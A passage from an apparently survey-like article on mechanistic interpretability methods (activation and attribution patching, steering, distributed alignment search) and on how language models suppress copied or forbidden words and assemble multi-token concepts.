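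Zhou and colleagues apply the restriction at the last token in two ways. In the windowed version, they sink a few neighbouring layers and hold the attention patterns in all other layers fixed, to locate the layers that matter. In the cumulative version, they sink every layer from a chosen one to the end. This resembles a logit-lens reading at that layer, but the logit lens skips all later layers, while here the later MLP layers still run. Neither version separates suppression from construction, because sinking a layer removes both the support for "dog" and the evidence against "frog" that it brings.

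### Corruption method, metric and window of layers

Much of current practice is based on Zhang and Nanda's comparison of methods and Heimersheim and Nanda's advice. Zhang and Nanda corrupted prompts either by adding random noise to the embeddings of the key words or by swapping those words for similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum". When they patched MLP layers in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16 that barely appeared with swapped words. Across settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise.

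Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states that real text never produces. In GPT-2 Small they studied sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the model should predict "Mary". One attention head that normally helps by detecting the repeated name appeared to harm performance under noise, and its usual attention pattern had largely disappeared. They call this evidence tentative and do not claim that results obtained with noise are illusory, but they recommend swapping words instead. The pairs with "not" and "indeed" are swaps of this kind.

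The choice of metric matters particularly for suppression. On the same task, with swapped names, patching scores based on the probability of the correct name detected only one of two heads known to work against it. Scores based on the logit difference detected both. Probability can miss such heads because it has little room to fall when it is already near zero. If "dog" and "frog" were the only words, a logit difference of −5 would give "dog" a probability of 0.7%. Raising the difference by 2 would raise that probability to 4.7%, while lowering it by 2 would reduce the probability only to 0.1%.

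Counting changed answers misses effects such as a fall in the logit difference between two answers from +6 to +1, which leaves the preferred answer the same. For their patching experiments, Zhou and colleagues gave each prompt several correct and incorrect answers and compared the average logits of the two groups. Using several answers makes a component less likely to look important only because it affects one word, such as "dog".

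Yoon and colleagues normalised the gap between the log-probabilities of the two full answers, which also works for answers of several tokens. They also report the two log-probabilities separately, which shows how much each one changed, unlike the normalised shift alone. For example, restoring five heads in Gemma 3-12B-IT to their outputs on the original question produced a normalised shift of 21.4%, with the original answer's log-probability rising by 3.44 nats and the alternative's falling by 2.34.

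Researchers also choose how many layers to patch at once. Zhang and Nanda found that restoring a window of several adjacent MLP layers together gives a more pronounced peak than restoring them one at a time and adding the effects. A window can reveal layers that matter only in combination, but it doesn't show which of those layers caused the effect. Yoon and colleagues used windows of four layers, so a peak in their results corresponds to a group of layers.

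### Attribution patching and its errors

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component on every prompt. In Gemma 3-12B-IT, the layers in which Yoon and colleagues looked for neurons involved in negation contain 353,280 of them. Attribution patching, a shortcut that Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates all the effects on a prompt from one backward pass, the computation that gives the gradient of the output with respect to every activation. If patching changes an activation a by δ, and M is the metric,

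exact effect = M(a + δ) − M(a)

estimate = gradient of M at a · δ

The estimate is accurate if M changes roughly in a straight line between a and a + δ. Suppose M = a², with a = 1 and δ = 2. The exact effect is 9 − 1 = 8, but the gradient at a = 1 is 2, so the estimate is 2 × 2 = 4.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, examined where such errors come from. The main source is the way the rest of the network responds to the patch, not the curvature of the patched component's own activation function. In three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Earlier corrections that relied on local curvature therefore missed most of the problem. Zhang and Wang instead add the second-order term of the Taylor expansion,

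corrected estimate = gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of M. In the example, H = 2 and the extra term is ½ · 2 · 2² = 4, which gives the exact answer of 8. A computation called a Hessian-vector product supplies this term with one more backward pass and without building the whole matrix.

A single correction can overshoot when the patch is large, so they also split δ into K equal steps and correct each one. The table gives the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The name task is the one with John and Mary.

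| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 |

The correction works very well on the name task in two of the models. But on Pythia-410M a single correction step more than doubles the error, and on factual prompts in Llama-3.1-8B most of the error remains after five steps. Without a correction, attribution patching can be badly wrong about individual heads. In GPT-2, it ranked a head that detects repeated names 27th when its true rank was 7th, underestimating its effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction moved the head to 12th.

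Zhang and Wang also compute a warning score by dividing the size of the second-order term by that of the first-order estimate. In the a² example the score is 4/4 = 1, so the error may be as large as the estimate. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and most of those estimates were not that far off.

In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) patch a small sample of components exactly and shift the remaining estimates by the median error, because the errors of many components on a single prompt have the same sign. This lowered the error by up to 26% compared with using the same computation to check the largest estimates. For average effects over many factual prompts, corrections learned from a few earlier prompts reduced the error by 75% to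 79%.

Yoon and colleagues used attribution patching, which relies on gradient estimates, only to select neurons. They then measured the effect of those neurons by patching them directly. Restoring 256 of them in Gemma 3-12B-IT closed 24.7% of the gap, compared with 0.1% for random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer. Gradient errors cannot have produced that effect, but they may have caused the researchers to miss other neurons.

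### Steering with a mean difference

Patching copies everything that differs between two runs at the chosen place, including details particular to that pair. To test for something that many pairs share, researchers can average the differences. Yoon and colleagues computed

d = average of (state on the negated prompt − state on the original prompt)

at the final prompt token, then subtracted β · d from the state on new negated prompts, with β setting the strength. Adding or subtracting a fixed vector in this way is known as steering. If the same vector turns the answer back to "Madrid" on a question about Spain and to "Paris" on one about France, it can't be carrying a particular answer. It is more likely to carry a general signal that the question contains a negation.

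The effect of the intervention depends on the layer. At layer 24 with β = 1, the share of negated questions on which the model gave its original answer rose from 4.6% to 41.8% in Gemma 3-12B-IT and from 1.1% to 11.6% in Qwen3.5-9B. In Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct it barely changed, from 19.6% to 19.7%. But subtracting the vector at layer 14 in Llama, on a somewhat different set of questions, closed 21.0% of the log-probability gap. A failed intervention at one layer is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks such a signal.

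Yoon and colleagues extended the test to find which components carry the effect. They removed the signal and then restored selected heads and neurons to their values on the unmodified negated prompt. If restoring them brings back the negated answer, the signal works at least partly through those components.

### Distributed Alignment Search

A steering vector is an average, and a model may represent a concept in several directions at once. Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which Geiger and co-authors introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), uses gradient descent to find a subspace, a small set of directions, in which an intervention has a specified effect. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes it as activation patching in a transformed set of coordinates.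 In Yoon and colleagues' version, h(x) is the state on one prompt, h(x′) the state on another, and the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1:

patched state = h(x) + U Uᵀ (h(x′) − h(x))

If h(x) = (3, 1), h(x′) = (−1, 2), and U is the single direction (1, 0), the patched state is (−1, 1), with the first coordinate from x′ and the second from x. During training, DAS rotates U until such swaps have the desired effect.

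The effect a subspace is trained to produce defines what it means. Yoon and colleagues trained one kind of subspace on pairs of questions from the same category, such as the capitals of Spain and France. They adjusted U so that the swap made the second question's answer as probable as possible on the first question. For another kind, they paired questions from different categories and rewarded any answer from the second category. They trained both on questions without negation, then held them fixed and measured how "not" moved the state within each. This let them test whether negation changes the category of the answer or only which member of that category is most probable.

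The original method needs a manual search for the right number of dimensions. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the size of the subspace along with its direction.

Even when interventions on a subspace have the predicted effects, the subspace may be made up of simpler representations. Geiger and co-authors found a subspace that corresponded perfectly to whether one word entails another, but they could split it into representations of the words' identities. Similarly, a subspace that behaves like "not an amphibian" might consist of one part for "not" and one for "amphibian", so finding it would not prove that the model had constructed the combined concept.

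### Misleading subspaces and abnormal activations

A subspace patch can have the right effect by a route that the model never uses. Makelov and co-authors show this with a network of three hidden neurons in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). The first neuron copies the input but has no connection to the output. The second is connected to the output but dormant, so it stays at 0 whatever the input. The third copies the input and determines the output. Let the output be 2 · (second neuron) + (third neuron), and patch from input 5 into input 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2:

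| State | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| input 1, patched | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The patch changes the output exactly as a real change of input would, without changing the third neuron. It uses a difference in the disconnected neuron to set the dormant one to 2, a value it never takes when the network runs normally.

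Makelov and co-authors suggest removing the disconnected part of the direction and patching again. Here that leaves only the second neuron, which has the same value for both inputs, so the effect disappears, which shows that the original effect was an illusion. If the effect had stayed about the same, that would have been evidence against an illusion. They also compare how much the activations vary along the two parts, since activations vary very little along a dormant direction. Wu and co-authors dispute their interpretation of one such case in a language model, so how often dormant pathways explain DAS results remains contested.

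Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, try to explain why swapping only a learned direction often moves the output further than swapping the entire state. On CausalGym, a benchmark for such methods, the typical DAS score is two to three times that of patching the whole state. They prove that, to first order, the effects of swapping perpendicular parts of the state add up to the effect of swapping the whole. If the whole state shifts the logit difference by 6 and a learned direction shifts it by 9, the remainder must shift it by −3. The larger effect therefore doesn't show that the direction isolates the concept more cleanly. Training may have found a direction that leaves out the parts of the state with the opposite effect.

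Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of the excess to the training objective. Standard DAS keeps rewarding a higher probability for the target answer, even after the direction's effect exceeds that of patching the whole state. At the last state before the output in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained this way on film reviews moved the answer three times as far as the whole state did. When they instead trained directions to match the effect of changing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared. Inside the network, standard DAS also found effects at places where patching the whole state had no significant effect.

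Yoon and colleagues' objectives also reward ever higher probabilities, so the effects they measure in their subspaces could be inflated in the same way. To validate the subspaces, they also swapped the full state, the part outside the subspace, and five random subspaces of the same size. The random subspaces test whether swapping any subspace of that size would have had the effect, and the full-state swap gives the reference that Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend.

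## How do models hold back a word that is already in the prompt or already recalled?

Some of the first suppressing components that researchers found seemed to hurt the model's performance. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traced how GPT-2 Small completes sentences in which Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands a drink to someone whose name is left blank. The model correctly predicts "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Certain attention heads detect the repeated name. S-inhibition heads use this information to steer later heads, called name movers, away from both mentions of "John", and the name movers then copy "Mary" to the output. The model thus avoids "John" by retrieving it less. But the researchers also found heads that lower the logit of "Mary", the correct answer. They called these negative name movers and speculated that such heads help the model hedge, since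 training penalises confident mistakes heavily.

### Copy suppression in GPT-2 Small

In 2023, McDougall and colleagues studied these negative heads on ordinary text instead of a single task. They focused on L10H7 (head 7 in layer 10), which makes "love" less likely after "All's fair in love and", and concluded that its main function is copy suppression. When earlier layers predict a word that is already in the text, the head attends back to that word and makes it less likely. On the name task, the name movers predict "Mary", so the head also lowers "Mary", but not by enough to change the top answer. Across ordinary text, the head worsens almost as many predictions as it improves, but it helps on average.

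To check the description, the researchers sampled from the 5% of completions on which the head had the greatest effect, which account for half of its benefit. They counted a completion as copy suppression if it met three conditions:

- one of the model's ten likeliest predictions before the head acts already occurs in the text;
- that word is among the two the head attends to most;
- it is also among the ten words whose logits the head lowers most.

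Eighty percent of the sampled completions met all three conditions. In one, the text reads "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe", and the head makes another "Adobe" less likely as the next word, in favour of "passwords".

The head's weights support the same account. As the section on readouts described, the matrix that controls what L10H7 writes makes it lower the scores of most words it attends to. McDougall and colleagues also tested the matrix that controls where it attends. They gave the head the unembedding vector of one word, as if the model were predicting that word, and computed how strongly the head would attend to every word in the vocabulary. For 95.72% of words, the strongest match was the word itself. GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so a head that only looks for repeats of the current word might produce a similar result. But the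 match was much weaker when the researchers replaced the prediction with the ordinary representation of the current word.

They also tested whether prediction affects attention. On the name task, L10H7 normally attends more to "Mary" than to "John". When the researchers replaced what it receives from the name movers with outputs from other prompts, the gap in attention shrank to 0.08. For L11H10, the other main negative head, the gap shrank to 0.0006.

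### What the figure of 76.9% measures

McDougall and colleagues then tested how much of L10H7's behavior this account explains, using an ablation that removes everything else the head does. At each position, the ablation keeps the head's output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicts at that point, and replaces the rest with averages. From each of those tokens, it keeps only the part of the output vector that lowers the token's own logit. After "All's fair in love and", the head can still lower the logit of "love", but it can affect other words' logits only through the overlap between the words' vectors.

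The researchers compared the model's predictions under this ablation with its normal predictions, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If *p* is the normal probability of a token and *q* its probability after the ablation,

D = sum over all tokens of p · log(p / q)

This is 0 when nothing has changed. They averaged D over OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data, and used the removal of the head's direct effect as a reference:

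effect explained = 1 − D(copy suppression kept) / D(direct effect removed)

With invented values of 0.00231 and 0.010, this gives 1 − 0.231 = 76.9%, the published result. The figure rises to 88.1% on the 1% of completions where removing the head changes the predictions most. Restricting only which tokens the head draws on preserves 95.2% of the effect, while restricting only what it writes preserves 81.1%. Most of the unexplained part therefore comes from the head writing output that does something other than suppress the word.

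The percentage recovered depends on the measure. It is 82% using the average change in the model's loss, but only 45% using the absolute size of the change on each completion, which prevents gains and losses from cancelling. KL divergence gives little weight to words to which the model assigns very low probability, even when one of them is correct. L10H7's 76.9% on the KL measure is the highest score in the last three layers, but many other heads there score above 50%, so it is less distinctive of copy suppression than it first appears.

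The ablation also takes the head's attention weights as given. To test whether the model's predictions explain those weights, McDougall and colleagues recomputed them using only the part of the residual stream that points towards each candidate word. This preserved just 25% of the head's effect. Allowing for related words, such as "prison" and "prisons", and fitting a scale and an offset for every token raised the figure to 61%. The head seems to suppress a small family of word forms, and something other than the predicted word also affects its attention. In *All's Fair in Love and Love*, a post about the project, the researchers say that not understanding this other input is the project's main limitation.

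### Suppression makes ablations misleading

Copy suppression also helps explain self-repair, the tendency of later components to compensate when a researcher ablates an earlier one. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives a simple example. Suppose a name mover adds 2 to the logit of "Mary", and a negative head subtracts 1.4 in response. Ablating the name mover removes both contributions, because the negative head no longer has anything to suppress. The logit falls by only 0.6, so a researcher who looked only at that drop would greatly underestimate the name mover's contribution.

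On the name task, McDougall and colleagues ablated the three main name movers and measured how much each later head's direct contribution to the logit difference changed. L10H7 and L11H10 produced 39% of the total compensation. Much of the rest came from backup heads, which work differently. They attend less to a name when the name movers are already copying it, so when the name movers are ablated, they attend to it more and copy it themselves.

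Suppressing heads can also compensate for each other. Once L10H7 has suppressed a word, L11H10 suppresses it less. If a researcher ablates L10H7, L11H10 partly makes up for the loss, so ablating one such head can underestimate how much the model suppresses.

Self-repair also occurs in models other than GPT-2 and through components other than negative heads. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated an attention layer and found that another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and could explain the redundancy. They also found that late MLP layers lower the probability of whichever token is currently most likely. *Explorations of Self-Repair* adds two more sources of self-repair, the final normalisation step and small sets of MLP neurons that stop counteracting a signal once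 it disappears.

### What later studies found about copy suppression

McDougall and colleagues offered several guesses about why such heads form. One was that models first learn to copy words from the text indiscriminately and later learn to correct for it. They suggested checking models saved at different points in training. Dahiya and Blondin (2026) did something close to this in *Copying Before Suppression*, using the Pythia models, whose developers released 154 snapshots of each training run.

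Early in training, these models do worse than chance on the name task. At step 2,000 of 143,000, Pythia-160M gives the right name a higher logit than the repeated name on only 31.7% of prompts, although its general language modelling is improving. Dahiya and Blondin found heads that copy the repeated name to the output. Replacing these heads' outputs with averages from prompts without a repeated name raised the right name's logit by 0.80 relative to the repeated name's. The head that most suppresses the repeated name at the end of training was still almost inactive, with 0.9% of its attention on the second mention of that name, compared with 93.4% at the end.

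They then put the head's fully trained weights into the early model and changed nothing else. In Pythia-160M, the logit difference rose from −0.75 to +0.85, which is 35% of the way to its final value of +3.79. In the 410M and 1B models, the same transplant closed 68% and 41% of the gap. Suppression by this one head is therefore enough to reverse the early preference on many prompts. Replacing the head's output with its average in the finished 160M model lowered the logit difference by 2.66, but the model still preferred the right name on 78% of prompts, so other components also contribute.

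This order fits the idea that suppression develops to correct copying, but doesn't prove it. Dahiya and Blondin can't explain why copying develops first, and the training data might determine the order. Their heads lower the repeated name, which is the wrong answer, whereas the negative name mover L10H7 lowers the right one. This difference is partly because they chose the heads whose removal did the most damage.

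L10H7 and L11H10 are also active in other tasks. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) found that the two heads suppress the name of a country mentioned in the prompt. When the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with averages that carried no information about the particular country, the suppression weakened in layer 10 but remained strong in layer 11. Other components evidently also help suppress words that appear in the prompt.

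Heads with the same pattern in their weights can work by different mechanisms. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes small models trained to sort lists of numbers, in which one head copies numbers to the output and another suppresses them. The two heads work in parallel, so the suppressing head can't react to what the copying head has written. It seems to make small adjustments to the copying head's output. It therefore suppresses a copied token without the first of McDougall and colleagues' three steps, an earlier prediction to respond to.

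No one has yet specified when L10H7 suppresses a word and when it lets the model repeat one legitimately. *Case Study*, an outside assessment of the copy-suppression evidence, lists this as an open question and notes that the original researchers only removed the head, never amplified it, and didn't measure whether a stronger copying signal produces stronger suppression. There is some evidence on both points. In the name task, McDougall and colleagues added increasing amounts of a name mover's output to the negative heads' input, and the heads' attention to the name rose with it. Campregher and colleagues, in *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* (2025), strengthened heads that favour a model's stored facts over false statements in the prompt. The heads could then also inhibit correct facts, which suggests that they suppress copied words in general rather than recognising false ones.

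### Listing answers without repeating one

A model that lists three Chinese cities has to hold back words it produced itself. After it has given Beijing and Shanghai, its attention heads might stop retrieving those two, or the model might retrieve all the cities it knows and then suppress the ones it has used. Yan and Jia investigated which of these happens in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct.

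They asked about cities in 168 countries, songs by 2,077 artists and films with 8,790 actors, and kept only the cases where all three answers were correct. This left 122 countries, 261 artists and 1,285 actors for Llama, and slightly fewer of each for Mistral. The results therefore cover only correct lists and don't show what goes wrong when a model repeats itself.

Early decoding, which applies the logit lens to the output of each attention and MLP layer, showed the overall sequence. In the middle layers, attention brings information about the subject, such as "China", to the last position. From there on, the MLP layers raise the logits of all three answers at every step, including answers the model has already given. From around layer 28 of 32, both attention and MLP layers lower the logits of the answers already given. Because the model still promotes "Beijing" after giving it, weaker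 retrieval alone can't explain why the model doesn't repeat it. Yan and Jia call this mechanism promote-then-suppress.

Yan and Jia next used causal tracing to find which parts of the prompt matter. They added noise to the subject or to the previous answers, then restored the original activations of selected components. Restoring activations at the most important places raised the probability of the next answer by about 0.55. This shows that the model depends on both the subject and the previous answers, but not what it uses them for. They used Token Lens to answer that question for attention. For the MLP layers, they knocked out attention from the last position to the chosen tokens in every layer and compared the MLP outputs with and without that attention.

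| Tokens the model draws on | Effect through attention | Effect through MLP layers |
|---|---|---|
| subject | raises the subject in middle layers, lowers it from about layer 28 | raise the answers, lower the subject in late layers |
| previous answers | lowers those answers in the last layers | lower those answers further, raise new ones |
| last token itself | raises all three answers, most of all the next one | raise the answers even more when this route is blocked |

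Attention finds the answers already given, because MLP layers can't look at other positions. MLP layers supply most of the recalled answers and strengthen the suppression that attention begins. Previous answers also help the model recall new ones. For example, having "Beijing" in the list makes the MLP layers lower the score for "Beijing" and raise the score for "Guangzhou". The last row of the table resembles self-repair, with the MLP layers compensating for a missing contribution from attention.

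The knockout acts in all layers at once, so a change in the MLP output of layer 28 may only carry forward an effect that began in layer 15. Yan and Jia acknowledge a similar difficulty with recall, because they can't tell whether a layer retrieves an answer from the model's weights or amplifies one already in the residual stream. They also used only one prompt wording for each combination of model and dataset.

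It remains unclear whether different heads promote and suppress words. Yan and Jia counted a head as promoting on an input if its logit for the subject or any answer was more than one standard deviation above its layer's average, and as suppressing if any of these logits was more than one standard deviation below it. Heads that often promoted also tended to suppress often, which Yan and Jia think suggests that the two may not be independent. But heads that write long vectors will pass both thresholds more often than others, whatever their function. A head that raises "Guangzhou" while lowering "Beijing" would also count as both promoting and suppressing.

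### Forbidding the correct answer

An instruction can require a model to hold back a fact it has just recalled. In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) told Llama-2-7b-chat, an open model from Meta, to answer truthfully in one word but never to say a certain word. They then gave it the beginning of a statement, such as "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of". The forbidden word was either the correct answer, "California", or a wrong one, such as "Florida".

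On average, forbidding the right answer lowered its odds by a factor of more than 1,000 compared with forbidding a wrong one. A thousandfold reduction in odds would lower a probability of 99% to about 9%. But the researchers had selected for a strong effect. From 2,634 statements, they kept only those for which the model normally gave the right answer with a probability above 50% and for which forbidding it cut the odds at least a hundredfold.

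To find the components responsible, they split the final residual stream into 1,057 terms, one for the embedding, one for each of the 1,024 attention heads and one for each of the 32 MLP layers. They ranked the terms by first-order patching:

importance of a term = log-odds of the answer with this term taken from the "California" run − log-odds with every term from the "Florida" run

where the log-odds of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)). They averaged this over the dataset, and the most negative terms suppress the answer most. Because the other terms stay fixed, the score covers only direct contributions to the output, as direct logit attribution does.

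Moving the top 35 terms together, from 28 heads and 7 MLP layers, suppressed the right answer as much on average as moving all 1,057. Llama-2-13b-chat needed 36 terms and the 70b model 34. The remaining terms are not necessarily inactive, because the whole model's net effect also includes components that work in the opposite direction.

The model's wrong answers suggest that it suppresses the fact without constructing an alternative. When the prompt forbade an incorrect word, the model's most likely answers might be "Football", "Futbol", "FOOT" and "Tennis". When it forbade "Football", the top answer was reliably "Tennis", the next candidate that wasn't a variant of "Football". We would expect this if the model ranks the forbidden word and its variants lower and leaves the order of the other candidates unchanged.

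### What the varied heads imply for clean circuits

The ten most important heads seem similar to L10H7 at first. They attend to the forbidden word far more than other heads do, and their weights tend to lower the logit of whatever word they attend to. Wang and colleagues measured this tendency with a suppression score, which compares a head's effect on the logit of the word it attends to with its effect on the logits of other words. A negative score means the head lowers the attended word's logit in particular.

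| Heads | Mean attention to the forbidden word | Mean suppression score |
|---|---|---|
| ten most important in the 7b model | 19.64% | −1.22 |
| all other heads in the 7b model | 0.86% | 0.12 |
| L18H9, ranked 1st in the 7b model | 57.1% | −2.5 |
| L31H27, ranked 12th in the 7b model | 0.04% | −0.4 |
| L34H6, ranked 2nd in the 13b model | 40.2% | −2.5 |
| L39H23, ranked 3rd in the 13b model | 1.04% | −0.5 |

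Neither a head's attention to the forbidden word nor its weights reliably show whether it is one of the 35 heads in the group. L31H27 helps suppress the answer but attends very little to the forbidden word, so it must rely mainly on information from other positions. L19H13, another head in the 7b model, attends to the forbidden word more than L31H27 does and has more suppressive weights, yet it is not in the group.

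The heads also attend to the forbidden word more when it is the correct answer. The instruction alone can't explain this, since both versions of the prompt forbid a word. Like L10H7, the heads seem to respond partly to what the model is about to output. But Wang and colleagues couldn't fully work out the attention mechanism of a single suppressing head.

Head L27H29 tends to attend to "California" even when another word is forbidden, and the researchers found a way to exploit this. With "floor" as the forbidden word, the 7b model normally completes the sentence about the bridge with "California" at a probability of 96.3%. When the researchers changed the start of the instructions to "You are an obedient assistant from California", the probability dropped to 17.7% and "San Francisco" became the top answer. Restoring the outputs of the top three suppressing heads to their values without the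 added phrase raised the probability of "California" to 59.9%, and restoring four MLP layers as well raised it to 94.3%. The suppressing heads respond to cues that usually accompany a prohibition instead of comparing the answer with the forbidden word, so mentioning the answer in the prompt can trigger them even when the answer is allowed.

A full explanation of the task would have to describe many of the 35 components separately, because this small group doesn't carry out one shared procedure of reading the forbidden word, recognising it as the answer and lowering it. It would also have to explain how the components interact, since moving many of them together had a larger effect than the sum of their individual effects. Describing L10H7 alone took a whole study, and much of what directs its attention remains unexplained.

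Wang and colleagues suggest two reasons the outlook might be better. More capable models might use simpler mechanisms, or heads and MLP layers might be the wrong units, and a different decomposition might reveal a simpler structure. There is little evidence for the first possibility. They found no equivalent of the California trick in the 70b model, but they had studied only the 7b model's attention in detail, and the number of components barely changed with size. Later work by Campregher and colleagues on conflicts between stored facts and the prompt also gives little reason to expect one general suppressor in larger models, because the heads they studied behaved differently across subject areas and the larger models showed more specialised patterns.

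## How do models build a concept that no single word of the prompt carries?

It is hard to tell whether a model has built a vector for "not an amphibian", because no one knows in advance what that vector should look like. When the finished concept has a name, researchers can look for it. For example, a prompt may contain a word split into pieces, a word that the model has to express in another language, or a description of something without its name.

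### Words split into several tokens

Llama-2-7b's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means north or east. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the last piece is the first position at which the model can combine all four.

Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, looked for signs that Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b combine several tokens into one concept. At every layer, they trained linear probes to predict the token at a position and the tokens just before it. The probes' accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers at the last token of multi-token words and names, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", but not at other tokens. This suggests that the model replaces information about the individual tokens with something else, but it doesn't show what. The drop is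 also an unreliable way to find words. When the researchers used it to extract a vocabulary from Wikipedia articles, they missed nearly all the multi-token words and names in both models. Of the sequences they did extract, 44.9% were real multi-token words or names in Llama-2-7b, but only 5% were in Llama-3-8b.

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, looked for the whole word in the model's hidden states. They split words that have their own token, such as "cats", into pieces, such as "ca" and "ts", and fed the pieces to the model. They then used a logit lens to find the token whose vector was closest to the hidden state at the last piece. They projected onto the input embeddings because they were looking for the current word, not the next one. At layer 15 of Llama-2-7b, the closest token was the original word in more than 80% of cases.

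A word like "unhappiness" has no token of its own, so the logit lens can't find it. Researchers instead used Patchscopes, which inserts an internal vector into a second prompt and lets the model express it in words. The second prompt asked the model to repeat a word, with the vector in that word's place. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, Llama-2-7b wrote out the full word 64% of the time. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's vector led the model to write out the word.

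Kaplan and colleagues also tested whether the model needs the assembled word. They split country names in two and asked Llama-2-7b for the capitals, which it got right 88% of the time. Removing the MLP outputs that promoted the whole name, in about 5% of the layers, reduced accuracy to 41%. Removing the same number of random MLP outputs reduced it to 74%, so general damage explains less than half of the drop.

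*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) shows most clearly how the pieces combine. The researchers paired splits that the model assembles well with splits that it assembles badly. For example, "po" and "or" give a vector close to the one for "poor", while "err" and "or" give a vector much less like the one for "error". Both splits end in "or", so the state at the last piece can differ only through what attention brings from the first. The researchers copied the attention output at "or" from the "poor" run into the "error" run, in layer 1 of Llama-2-7b (the second layer, as numbering starts at zero). The vector in layer 30 then resembled "poor". On average, such patches closed 53% of the gap in similarity to the source word (here "poor").

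They also used pairs that share the first piece, such as "folder" and "food", both split after "fo". For these pairs, patching the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, but patching the output of the layer 1 MLP closed 53%. Attention therefore delivers information about the first piece, and the MLP combines it with the last piece. The attention output alone hardly resembles the finished word. The outputs of the three most important heads had an average cosine similarity of 0.053 to the word's embedding, where 1 would mean the same direction.

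The same patch closed only 6.2% of the gap for phrases that need no assembly, such as "the cat" and "a cat", compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure. Busigin and Pinter found the same division of labour in twelve models, and constructing "not an amphibian" would require it too. Their method only works for words that also exist as single tokens, which excludes the rare words and names that models always have to assemble.

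### Heads that copy meanings instead of tokens

Once a model has assembled a word, other components can move it as a unit. The induction heads that researchers had long known about continue a repeated sequence one token at a time. If a text contains "waxwing" as "w", "ax" and "wing", and "w" appears again later, an induction head attends to the earlier "ax" and makes it more likely to come next. This works even for nonsense, but it can't translate a word, because the translation's tokens aren't in the text.

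*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes a second type, the concept induction head. It attends to the end of the word that comes next, where the assembled representation is, and copies that representation. To find such heads, the researchers patched each head's output at the position just before "waxwing" and measured whether "ax" became more probable after "w", one step later. A head that copies single tokens would make "w" more probable, but not "ax". Single heads had tiny effects. The strongest one in Llama-2-7b raised the probability by 0.0011 on average, about ten times as much as the second strongest. The main evidence therefore comes from changing many heads together.

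When the researchers replaced the outputs of the top concept heads with averages, Llama-2-7b became worse at giving translations, synonyms and antonyms for a list of words, but it could still copy nonsense. Ablating the token-copying heads had the opposite effect. The model could still copy ordinary English words after either ablation, because it can copy them with either set of heads.

After Feucht and colleagues ablated 32 of Llama-2-7b's 1,024 heads, all token copiers, the model paraphrased a sentence that it had been able to copy word for word. It changed "In many cases have caught myself" to "I have caught myself many times" and dropped the phrase "not without pleasure". Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as a single line that did the same thing. These are individual examples, and the researchers chose 32 because it produced paraphrases without stopping the copying altogether. The two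 routes were also harder to separate in Pythia-6.9b, where ablating token heads damaged translation too. The researchers have no good explanation for this, but note that Pythia was trained on far less text than the other models.

If concept heads carry meanings, their outputs should not depend on the language. The researchers asked Llama-2-7b to translate a word from Spanish to Italian and, in a separate prompt, a different word from Japanese to Chinese. They copied the outputs of the top concept heads from the first prompt into the second. When the Spanish word meant "child", the model wrote the Chinese word for "child". The copied outputs changed which word the model translated but not the language it wrote in. This worked best with about 80 heads, or 8% of the total.

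Function vector heads, a different group, carry information about the task. Patching them from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one made the model translate the original word into English instead of Russian. Patching from Spanish–Italian into Japanese–Chinese did not switch the output language in the same way, so the concept heads separate word from language more cleanly.

In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) used the weights of the concept heads to extract the part of Llama-2-7b's hidden states that these heads read. In that part, sums such as Athens − Greece + China were nearest to the right word, here "Beijing", 80% of the time, compared with 47% in the full hidden states. Word meanings therefore seem to be arranged more regularly in that part than in the full hidden states.

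### The unstated entity in a two-step question

To complete "The capital of the country where the Colosseum stands is", a model can first work out that the country is Italy and then recall Italy's capital. Researchers call Italy the bridge entity. But the model may instead answer "Rome" because "Colosseum" and "Rome" often occur together in its training data, so a correct answer does not show that it represented Italy.

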